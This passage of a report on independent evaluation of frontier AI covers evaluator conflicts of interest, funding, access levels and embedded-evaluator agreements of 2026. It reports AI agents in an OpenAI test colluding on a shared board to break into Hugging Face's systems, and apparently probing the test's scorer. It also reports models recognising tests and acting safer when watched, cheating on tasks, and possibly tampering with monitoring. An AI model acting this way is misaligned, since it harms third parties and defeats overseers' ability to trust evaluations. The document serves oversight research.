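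Only the first kind gives the outsider control of both the method and the conclusion. OpenAI chose a review for gpt-oss on the fair grounds that few outsiders have the equipment to run such large experiments. But a specialist who reviews Heron's 500 ransomware requests cannot report how Heron would have responded to 500 requests for help with fraud. An independent evaluator needs to be able to set the questions, follow up on surprising results and tell readers which tests the developer refused.

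### Shares, side contracts and later jobs

Suppose an evaluator owns $400,000 of shares in Heron's maker, and a bad report would lower their value by 10 per cent. Publishing it would cost her $40,000, even if her employer takes no money from the company. A ban on owning such shares would be hard to apply, because many experts in frontier AI have worked for developers and still hold some, and shares in a private company are difficult to sell at short notice. As a compromise, Brundage and colleagues propose barring the lead auditor from holding a direct stake in the company and requiring other team members to disclose theirs.

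Side contracts, like Arthur Andersen's consulting work for Enron (see section 4), give a company influence over the whole organisation that evaluates it. Under the AI Evaluator Forum letter, frontier developers should not own, govern or have other significant business with the organisations whose staff they admit. Meta's 49 per cent stake in Scale AI would probably rule Scale out. Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools to businesses is also hard to reconcile with the condition on other business.

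The prospect of a job with an AI company can influence an evaluator before the company has paid her anything. The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which someone who has worked for one side may not work for the other. An evaluator who starts discussing a job with the company whose model she is testing should also tell her employer and leave the project, because a cooling-off period that starts when she resigns can't protect the report she was writing before then.

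### Control over publication

OpenAI's terms before its 2026 pilots show how much control a developer can keep at this stage. Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. It says it does this to protect confidential information and check factual accuracy, but the contract excerpts it released give it broader control. Testers may use their findings for research and academic publication only after OpenAI approves the text in writing, and the excerpts don't limit its reasons for refusing.

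The definition of confidential information covers the tester's own work for OpenAI, the terms of the contract and the outputs of any model that OpenAI has not released by the planned publication date. If a tester finds that an internal model lies to its users, and OpenAI decides not to release that model, the tester needs written permission to tell anyone. One of the excerpts lifts most confidentiality duties after two years, but not those for trade secrets.

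OpenAI lists reports by METR, Apollo Research and Irregular that came out after it reviewed them, so it does approve publications. Readers cannot tell how many it refused or what it asked testers to change. It deserves some credit for publishing its terms, since most developers keep their contracts with evaluators secret.

A better rule would let the developer correct factual errors and remove only certain kinds of information. The AI Evaluator Forum letter limits redactions to critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security and public safety, and sets a time limit on the process. Evaluators also need to be able to tell readers when a redaction matters, so that readers can at least discount the published evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that METR acknowledged its report on AI research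 at Anthropic no longer included some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk.

### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum turned many of these conditions into a standard, AEF-1 ("Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations"), which includes a checklist for evaluators. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the standard dates from 4 December 2025, and Transluce founded and chairs the Forum. Other founding members include METR, the research organisation RAND and SecureBio.

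SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has published examples of its requirements under five headings, with an account of how it meets them:

| Part of AEF-1 | What SecureBio does |
|---|---|
| Sufficient access and resources | It asks for a version close to the one customers will get and another without safeguards. It discloses which versions it received and whether its access was inadequate. |
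| Conflicts of interest | It takes money for some assessments, to cover costs, and none for others. It discloses which, never accepts pay that depends on results and lets no developer control its work. |
| Analytic autonomy | It decides on the methods and controls the analysis and the wording. Developers see the report early so that they can point out confidential business information. |
| Transparent methods and results | It publishes the tests it ran, the tools and settings, the scores and the period of access. |
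| Sensitive information | It withholds dangerous details and protected intellectual property. Developers may not remove unfavourable findings, and it tells readers whether redactions materially affect its conclusions. |

AEF-1 sets demanding rules on scope and publication, but it relies more on disclosure for conflicts of interest. It forbids the developer from having organisational or financial control over the evaluator. An evaluator with many smaller ties can still comply by listing them.

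The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026) that even the disclosure rules have many gaps. One checklist question is whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors, so someone who left the developer last month, or who has an offer from it, can truthfully answer no. He cites METR's assessment of Anthropic, in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company while the checklist recorded no simultaneous employment. A researcher who had moved from OpenAI to METR worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and the report's checklist omitted his earlier job.

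The criticism of the checklist is right, but it is less damaging to the standard as a whole, because AEF-1 also contains a general duty to disclose potential conflicts. METR itself disclosed the job talks that Bak-Coleman cites. Still, disclosure of anything the checklist leaves out depends on how scrupulous the evaluator is. AEF-1 could easily fix the checklist by asking about pending offers and about interests from the previous 48 months, the period that the scientific journal PNAS treats as relevant.

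A less familiar problem arises when a developer's rival owns a stake in the evaluator. Goodfire is to assess OpenAI's systems, and Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 requires Goodfire to disclose it. On Bak-Coleman's reading, however, AEF-1 would not forbid a competitor from controlling an evaluator outright. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic controls Goodfire. American heart associations are stricter with the panels that write their medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

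### Rules that evaluators set for themselves

Some evaluators also have their own policies. Transluce applies its Independence and Transparency Policy alongside AEF-1. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing. Transluce will also publish which requests for access OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. METR's policy includes a useful general test, in which staff write down every potential conflict in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read the list would trust the assessment materially less.

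Such policies bind only the evaluator. Transluce can refuse OpenAI's money, but it cannot stop OpenAI from vetting its staff. SecureBio's principles include publishing its own reports where disclosure is appropriate, yet UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish the narrow reviews it does for that company. An evaluator that insists on better terms may lose the work to one that doesn't. A shared standard would reduce this danger only if most competent evaluators refused to work below it.

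### Who else could pay

Evaluators currently rely mainly on donations and payments from developers for funding. Brundage and colleagues want research into alternatives, with progress by the end of 2026, but they don't recommend one because there is so little evidence.

Donations let an evaluator turn down a developer's money, but they depend on the continued interest of a few donors. A charity that loses its main donor may have to take whatever contract is available. Government funding is larger and more predictable, and no developer can cancel it. But a government can change its institute's purpose or favour its own country's companies (see section 3).

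A common fund would let developers pay for assessments without controlling how the money is spent. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that each leading developer contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI. They estimate this at between $10 million and $50 million per company, roughly what large American companies pay for financial audits. The fund, run by an independent non-profit, would choose and pay the assessors. It would also set minimum requirements for their experience and security, and rotate those that work with a single company. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

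Under a levy based on capital expenditure, a developer that rents its computers from a cloud company might pay almost nothing, while the cloud company might pay a great deal. A levy on total spending on AI development, including rented computing, would be fairer.

Insurers could also pay for evaluations. Koivula and Tlaie take their inspiration from a steam boiler explosion that killed one person at a German brewery in 1865. More than twenty business owners responded by founding an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the German system of TÜV inspections for cars and other products. An insurer that covers Heron's maker loses money if an evaluator misses a serious fault, so it has a strong reason to hire a good evaluator.

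But an insurer, like a developer that fears lawsuits (see section 4), only cares about losses it would have to pay for. If its policy covers up to $200 million of damage, it has no financial reason to pay for tests that distinguish a $200 million accident from a $20 billion one. Koivula and Tlaie accept that this approach needs clear liability laws, and that AI risks could be too global and interconnected to insure like car accidents.

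### An evaluator with one big client

Suppose a testing firm called Linnet has an income of $5 million a year. Heron's maker pays it $3 million, or 60 per cent. The other $2 million comes from banks and hospitals that want AI products tested before they buy them. Linnet's costs are $4.5 million.

Linnet now finds a serious fault in Heron. Its managers think a blunt report would raise the chance of losing the contract from 10 to 40 per cent, which would reduce Linnet's expected income next year by $900,000. If the contract ended, Linnet would be short of $2.5 million a year, and savings of $1 million would last less than five months. Heron's maker doesn't have to threaten Linnet, because Linnet's managers can do this calculation themselves. Linnet would need to increase its income to $20 million a year for the same contract to make up only 15 per cent of it.

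Under a common fund, Heron's developer pays a fixed contribution whatever the evaluator, Linnet, reports. The fund assigns work by lottery among qualified firms, and Linnet receives $3 million of work testing several developers' models.

| | Heron's maker pays Linnet | The fund pays Linnet |
|---|---|---|
| Income that Heron's maker can withdraw | $3 million | None |
| Linnet's income if Heron's maker takes offence | $2 million | $5 million |
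| Result after costs | $2.5 million loss | $0.5 million surplus |

The fund would be affordable by Koivula and Tlaie's figures. Four companies at the bottom of their range would together contribute $40 million a year, enough for thirteen firms to receive as much as Linnet.

The fund alone would not make Linnet independent. If Heron's maker also paid Linnet $1 million a year for advice on its safeguards, the company would again supply about 17 per cent of Linnet's income, so the fund would have to forbid such contracts. The fund also could not stop Heron's maker from denying Linnet access to its unreleased models.

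### Donors, fund managers and lost expertise

When someone other than the developer funds an evaluator, it still matters what that funder wants. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces links between the members of the AI Evaluator Forum and the AI industry. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, many of them connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money to where it does the most good. These charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell and the evaluators had similar ties to them.

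His evidence establishes the links but doesn't show that a donor has changed a finding. He says his concern is the structure and whether the public can trust it. The direction of any bias is also uncertain. A donor with shares in Anthropic may prefer a mild report, while one who has spent millions on preventing an AI catastrophe may prefer an alarming one. Donors probably have more influence over which risks evaluators study than over particular results.

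Still, readers should be able to judge this for themselves. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 does not require evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies, and it should. Evaluators could also limit the share of their income that comes from any one donor, as they would for a client. Even without these safeguards, a donor has less power than a developer, because a donor cannot deny an evaluator access to a model or demand redactions.

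A more serious weakness of a common fund is that Linnet would now depend on it for 60 per cent of its income. If developers capture the fund, every report becomes unreliable, whereas a developer that captures its own evaluator affects only one company's reports. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, bring together the founding members and provide the initial funding. An independent non-profit would then take over, with advice from industry and civil society.

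A lot would depend on who appoints the non-profit's board. The manager could favour the industry without altering any report, by keeping a tough firm off the list of qualified assessors or a revealing test off the list of approved methods. Drawing lots and random re-checks by a second firm would limit this power (see section 4). Developers should have no majority on the board and no veto over the lists. Even with these safeguards, a voluntary fund would be fragile, because a company that disliked the results could stop contributing.

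The last objection is that strict independence would exclude the people who understand frontier models best. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide evaluate frontier AI safety full-time at specialised non-profits and state institutes. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Barring anyone who had worked for a developer in the past four years would make this shortage worse, and evaluators who never saw a developer's methods would soon have outdated knowledge of them.

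This is a good argument against long bans, but it doesn't apply to disclosure, which excludes no experts. Evaluators can also work closely with developers and remain independent. Linnet's staff could spend months alongside Heron's engineers, provided Heron could not use their pay, selection or report to pressure them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that people who recently left a developer take a limited technical role under a lead auditor without such ties. A former Heron engineer could then show the team how the safeguard works, while someone else decides whether it is good enough.

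## What an evaluator must be able to see and do

An evaluator who is free of a developer's influence may still lack the access she needs to test its model. If Heron's maker only lets her send prompts to the public chatbot, she cannot say what the model would do without its filter, or how it behaves when the company's own staff use it. Her conclusions also depend on how much time and computing power she has.

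### From prompts to company records

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes evaluators' access to AI models in the usual terms from software testing. Black-box access covers only a model's inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. White-box access covers the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and all its internal computations, and lets the evaluator train the model further. The paper adds a new term, "outside-the-box" access, for information about how a company builds and uses the model, including its code, training data and internal test results.

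As far as the public knew in early 2024, outsiders who tested the leading private models had little more than black-box access. Some developers have since offered more. OpenAI says the assessors it named in November 2026 will get checkpoints, source code and training data, and will talk with its engineers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Access | A claim about Heron that the evaluator can check | A claim she cannot check |
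|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The public chatbot refuses at least 99 per cent of a given kind of request | The model could not write ransomware even without its filter |
| Safeguards off, written reasoning visible | The filter, and not a lack of skill, stops the ransomware | No dangerous ability would appear after further training |
| White-box | A given amount of further training does not bring out a dangerous ability | The company monitors all the agents its staff use |
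| Documents, code, logs and staff | The company tested the same version that it sold | The company has shown her every relevant record |

An evaluator must be able to query Heron to test it, even after reading every company record.

An evaluator needs at least black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that repeated queries give concrete evidence of how a system behaves in practice, whatever kind of model is inside, and carry less risk than deeper access. Casper and colleagues object that a model accepts too many possible inputs to try them all, so evaluators tend to find only the failures they think to look for. Evaluators with only black-box access also have to test the whole product at once. If Heron refuses all 500 ransomware requests, the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the skill or the filter stopped the answer. The difference matters if the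 model is stolen, because the thief would run it without the filter.

Switching the filter off answers that question. Brundage and colleagues argue that evaluators need a version without safeguards to estimate the worst a model could do if the safeguards failed. Suppose this version of Heron writes usable code for 300 of the 500 requests. The evaluator now knows that only the filter protects the public, and she can spend the rest of her time on it. It is also useful for her to see the model's written reasoning, which can reveal whether a false answer was a mistake or a lie.

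White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient because a tester can calculate how a small change in the input would affect the output, instead of changing her prompt and checking whether the answer gets worse, as a black-box tester does. She can also look for dormant abilities. Developers train models to suppress dangerous knowledge picked up from the internet, but Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which further training on a few examples brought it back. This is a serious risk if the weights leak or customers can train the model themselves.

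Studying a model's internal computations might even provide evidence that a fault is absent, which is very hard to get from queries alone. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. A black-box tester can only collect cases in which Heron gives conservative and liberal users the same answer. A white-box tester who found that nothing in Heron's internal state distinguished the two kinds of user would have a stronger reason to say that it panders to neither. In practice, though, a capable chatbot that has just read "I'm a conservative" will almost certainly represent that fact internally, and the tester still won't know whether that representation affects the answer.

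An evaluator needs records and interviews to check claims about the company's conduct. They also improve tests of the model, because an evaluator with the developer's code doesn't have to rebuild it, and one who knows the internal results can test something else. Training data can reveal problems that prompting the model might never expose. For example, researchers who examined widely used public datasets found material related to child abuse that earlier checks had overlooked.

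### Why testing the final checkpoint falls short

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside evaluators have mostly tested checkpoints through a remote connection, and often only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is not enough.

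The most basic reason to give evaluators access to more than final checkpoints is that harm can happen before release, while the company is using the model internally. In July 2026, agents in one of OpenAI's own hacking tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. A rule that covered only final checkpoints would not have required anyone to test that model.

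Risk also depends on a company's procedures. Two companies could use identical copies of Heron, with one monitoring every agent and reading each alert within an hour, and the other monitoring a tenth of its agents and reading the alerts only on Mondays. A test of the checkpoint would give the same result for both companies.

Apollo's remaining reason is that models can often recognise a test (see section 1), which researchers call evaluation awareness. Apollo's chief executive, Hobbhahn (2025), reported signs of it in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, in 1 to 2 per cent of cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 20.6 per cent for some experimental models. Hobbhahn also described experiments in which models did more covert harm when researchers removed this awareness and less when they induced it, so awareness can make a model look safer than it is.

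Apollo's test of GPT-5.5 shows why access to the reasoning matters. Apollo led the model to believe that high scores might cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still answered correctly, but its reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test in 52 per cent of these runs, compared with none in the comparison runs. A black-box tester would have reported only the correct answers. The problem was worse with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one early checkpoint on 24 January and another two days later. Ivanov, a forum writer who quotes Anthropic's report on the model, says that the model's awareness of being tested was one reason Apollo could not properly assess its alignment.

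Whether a model's awareness of being tested spoils the results depends on how many tests it recognises and which ones. Suppose Heron misbehaves in 2 per cent of ordinary conversations, and an evaluator runs 300 realistic test conversations. She has a 99.8 per cent chance of seeing the fault. If Heron recognises a random half of the tests and behaves well in those, her chance is still 95 per cent. If it recognises 99 per cent of them, her chance falls to 6 per cent. More tests can make up for random recognition, but they don't help if Heron recognises exactly the situations that would expose the fault.

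Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make about whether its models try to subvert their developers:

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
- No model attempted it while the company was using it internally.
- Someone would detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

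Tests of the finished model mainly provide evidence about how it tends to behave. To check the claims about training and internal use, an evaluator needs training data and logs of the agents' actions.

Apollo would gain work if developers accepted this argument, but the UK AI Security Institute, which has nothing to sell, has made a similar proposal to test models at intervals throughout their lives. Tests could happen when a model passes the previous best during training, when a company gives it new tools, and when outside research gives users new ways to draw out its abilities. The last two can happen after release, so even the final checkpoint may need retesting.

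### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), in which the conclusion an auditor may draw depends on the auditor's access and time. Each level includes the access required for the level below. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Time and cost | Access | What auditors could conclude | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
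| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions by remote connection, written reasoning, filters on or off, a few internal documents | They found no evidence that the model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and anything the company hides |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training logs, incident records, interviews across departments | They repeated the company's own tests, and it followed its release procedure | Problems in parts they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud |
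| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, and any system, process or decision they ask to see | The company has done no undisclosed training above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, checks on the hardware and short-notice inspections by several teams | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even if it tried to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

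The levels help readers distinguish between clean reports. SecureBio had four days with Astra, for instance, while even an AAL-1 audit typically takes a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if large investments began soon.

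Cost is probably not the main obstacle. A few million dollars a year is less than the $10 million or more that Koivula and Tlaie would ask each developer to pay into a common fund (see section 5). The harder problems are missing technical methods and companies' reluctance to show outsiders so much. The scheme also bundles time and access, although a real assessment can have plenty of one and little of the other.

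### Six days at OpenAI

The investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had deep access but very little time. The agents in OpenAI's test were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and roughly 700 joined the attack. Two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist tried to establish what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their work and its limits in detail.

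The evaluators agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions included which models took part, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions and whether the design of the test contributed. The team planned to spend two days on site, but OpenAI invited it back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no payment, but OpenAI provided free use of GPT-5.6 Sol for the analysis, worth about $400,000.

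The team saw 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 agent transcripts, including the agents' full written reasoning, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. The team could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was not available to its own researchers either. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request each set of data.

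The extra visits improved the evidence considerably. At first the team had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen because they contained signs of the intrusion. That selection could easily have made participation in the attack look more common than it was. On the third visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were already in the first set, found by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The team then traced 100 randomly chosen messages and estimated that agents in its collection had produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Few evaluators can run this kind of check on how much a company has left out.

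Nobody could have read all this material in six days. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens (short pieces of text), so 1.5 million words each is a plausible estimate. That would make almost 2 billion words in total, and a person reading 300 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 54 years to read them. The team therefore delegated most of the analysis to AI agents, which produced well over a thousand pages. The agents made mistakes that the team took some time to notice. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The team found no case of the model lying in its analysis but was not confident that it would have noticed one.

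The investigators could still reconstruct the sequence of events, and they found that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, not to steal the answers. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack quickly joined in. Wijk and colleagues were less confident in these findings than in their understanding of simpler incidents, where people can check more of the evidence by hand.

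They could not say how training had produced this behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern or whether OpenAI's fixes would work, even with three more weeks on site, because the agreement excluded these questions. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that an investigation that also covered the causes in training could take weeks or months. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the public report except the general scope and terms of the work. The team says that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions was missing.

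### Computing, set-up and what a report should state

Few testers could have paid $400,000 for six days of computing. It would take about 13 per cent of a charity's $3 million annual budget. Ordinary tests of agents are expensive too. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues note in *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation* that several agents cost tens of thousands of dollars each to evaluate on a single hacking benchmark.

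A small token budget can also make a model look safer. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a British government test of hacking ability in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. Performance was still rising at the larger budget, so even that score was a lower bound on what the model could do. Heron's maker can lower Heron's measured danger without editing an evaluator's report if it gives her few credits or limits how fast she can send requests.

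Results also depend on the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI recommends choosing the harness to fit the claim. To estimate the most Heron can do, an evaluator should use the best set-up a capable user could reasonably build. To compare Heron with a rival, she should give both models the same tasks, budget, scoring and harness or set of harnesses. To test its safeguards, she should use the strongest attack that the adversary she has in mind could carry out.

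Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR estimated the length of tasks, measured in human working time, that GPT-5.4 could complete at a given success rate. The estimate fell from about 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers found that the model had cheated on some tasks and METR stopped counting those successes. Evaluators can make such a correction only if they read the test records as well as the scores.

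OpenAI wants reports to state the claim under test, the tasks, the exact version of the model and its safeguards, the harness and the budget. Reports should also explain how the evaluator checked for cheating, refusals, leaked answers, broken tasks and deliberate underperformance. Where possible, they should give the cost of each success. If Heron completes a hacking task in 2 per cent of attempts and each attempt costs $50, a success costs $2,500 on average. A criminal might consider that cheap, so the low success rate alone could be falsely reassuring.

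This is good advice, though it comes from a company whose own models are under test. OpenAI asks evaluators of its models' capabilities to include at least one run in Codex, its coding agent, because customers are likely to use the models that way, and it shares guidance on getting the best performance from the models. Evaluators should accept such help but not rely on it alone, since a developer could keep its most effective methods to itself. OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test for misaligned behaviour, which is what the Hugging Face investigators most needed to understand.

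### Developers' reasons for limiting access

Deeper access exposes trade secrets. Evaluators who work on site may see sensitive information unrelated to their task, and companies worry that they could take it to rivals, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The worry is reasonable because several evaluators test competing developers, but companies can do a lot to reduce the risk. When METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in the summer of 2026, OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site and gave them devices that never left the building. Charnock and colleagues also suggest vetting staff, keeping them away from unrelated work and imposing cooling-off periods. Apollo Research points out that an outsider can examine sensitive material and publish only the conclusion.

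Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, because AI companies regularly hire each other's staff. A few evaluators on short contracts add little to the risk the company already takes with its whole research staff.

The security of the weights is a stronger concern, but an evaluator seldom needs her own copy. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which she can run any analysis on the company's servers but cannot copy the weights. She could also develop her tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one. Some analyses would reveal enough to reconstruct the weights, so the developer needs a way to object to particular requests, and someone other than the developer should settle any dispute. Alternatively, evaluators could work in a secure room at the company. Nuclear inspectors have long worked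 in a similar way, with more than 300 experts from about 80 countries visiting facilities for the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Working on the company's machines is also risky for the evaluator. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that evaluators have secrets too, especially their test questions. If Heron's maker saw the 500 ransomware requests, it could train Heron to refuse those and little else. Secure access therefore has to hide the test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator.

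Tests can also harm other people, as the break-ins during Irregular's exercises did (see section 3). The danger is greatest when the model's safeguards are off, which is also when a test of its abilities is most informative. But OpenAI was running its own test when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so excluding outside evaluators would not have prevented that attack. The risk is a good reason to check before any dangerous test, including one run by the developer's staff, that the model cannot reach real systems. Small evaluators that cannot afford secure infrastructure could use the developer's for such tests.

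Charnock and colleagues mention two other concerns. Evaluators take up staff time, which standard contracts and a single contact person at the company could reduce. They may also uncover misconduct that brings lawsuits or bad publicity. A company can fairly ask for clear rules on what happens to such findings, but the risk does not justify refusing access, because finding misconduct is part of an evaluator's job.

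Even good reasons for withholding information become a problem if the developer alone decides when they apply. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) reports that, under its November 2026 agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo says OpenAI agreed not to withhold data just because it was unfavourable. Charnock and colleagues propose a better default, in which evaluators get the same access as employees who do similar work, plus anything else they request unless the company gives a specific reason for refusing.

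Technical difficulty is the loosest of OpenAI's three grounds, because almost any request for internal data is difficult to some degree. During the Hugging Face investigation, OpenAI told the investigators that, with the time and computing available, it was not feasible to reconstruct when each agent had taken each action. On their second visit, the investigators worked out a way to estimate the times themselves, though OpenAI's judgement may well have been honest.

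## Evaluators placed inside companies: the agreements of late 2026

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer for weeks or months and sees its internal material. Before September 2026, developers had tried this only for short periods and with a few people at a time. That month the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give evaluators roughly the access that employees have. By the end of November, Anthropic had come close to that level of access with one organisation, METR, while OpenAI had announced narrower agreements with four.

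### The September promises

On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on the industry to improve AI models more slowly. Embedded evaluators were the first step of his plan, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. They fit such a plan because a company can't see how fast its competitors' unreleased models are improving, so if several companies agreed to slow down, each would need some other way of knowing that the rest had done so.

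According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would follow Anthropic. Both companies were under pressure. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had contributed to an Anthropic researcher's resignation, and the researcher's warnings about AI drew lawmakers' attention.

Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access", which is ambiguous. An employee can usually read internal messages, search the code and ask colleagues questions without explaining why, but can't publish what she learns. An evaluator with exactly the same rights could learn almost everything about Heron but couldn't tell the public any of it. The promise is therefore valuable only if evaluators are also free to publish.

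Much of the negotiation that followed was about publication. Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to a Reuters report carried in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. But a company's secrets can also be evidence about a model's risks. On 14 October METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more flexible.

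### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had admitted six METR employees to work inside the company. They have company computers, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks, the risks that a model will pursue aims its developers did not intend.

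Evaluators still have no access to customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture (the design of the network). An evaluator of dangerous models can usually do without the first two, but architecture is more important. Developers catch some misconduct by reading a model's written reasoning, and a new design could let the model do more of its thinking in numbers that nobody can read. An evaluator who didn't know about the change might trust the monitoring too much. Clubic reports that Anthropic withholds architectural details because METR's evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it generally tries to share them, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

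The six also work separately from the rest of METR, and even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see their work. This makes leaks less likely but also prevents those colleagues from checking the team's analysis against the evidence.

#### Who may publish what

METR can publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can have passages removed only if they fall into narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR disagrees with a removal, it can say so publicly, as long as it does not reveal the removed text.

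The press describes this as Anthropic giving up its veto, which is true of a report as a whole but not of every passage in it. Accounts also differ on whether Anthropic can insist on a redaction. Reuters says it can "require" redactions, while UA.News, relaying TechCrunch, says it may "request" them. METR would have the final say over its own text if it could refuse a request, but could only complain if Anthropic can require the change. The right to complain is still useful, because a company that removed a passage for a weak reason would risk a public dispute.

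Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will have fewer rights. Anthropic is setting up three levels:

- Evaluators who do narrow investigations need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Evaluators with more information may publish without approval, subject to redactions they can dispute in public.
- METR alone has employee-like access, with similar publication rights to the middle group.

SecureBio is at the lowest level. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. This is a sensible way to build trust, but it gives SecureBio a reason not to offend Anthropic. Anthropic could remove this incentive by deciding on SecureBio's level before reading the findings.

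#### Anthropic's own tests of a good evaluator

Anthropic says evaluators should have deep expertise, access that extends to training and safeguards, freedom to publish, and independence, meaning that they hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it for money or operations. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, so it largely meets the independence condition.

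Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, is a much less convincing choice. Anthropic is arranging for Faculty to evaluate and red-team its models. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*, Anthropic and Accenture have each committed at least a billion dollars to developing new safeguards. If Faculty found that a safeguard did not work, it could be criticising something its parent company had paid to develop. Anthropic says its partnerships other than the one with METR are at an early stage, so it could still give Faculty's work to someone else.

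METR has published two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report since the announcement, one on 20 October about misalignment in high-stakes settings and the other on 5 November about the risks of automating AI research. Reviews like these are close to audits because they check the company's written claims. METR has the best terms of any evaluator in the industry, but in its report on AI research at Anthropic it still had to leave out some of the evidence that most influenced its conclusions (see section 5), so readers have to take part of its reasoning on trust.

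#### Whether six people are enough

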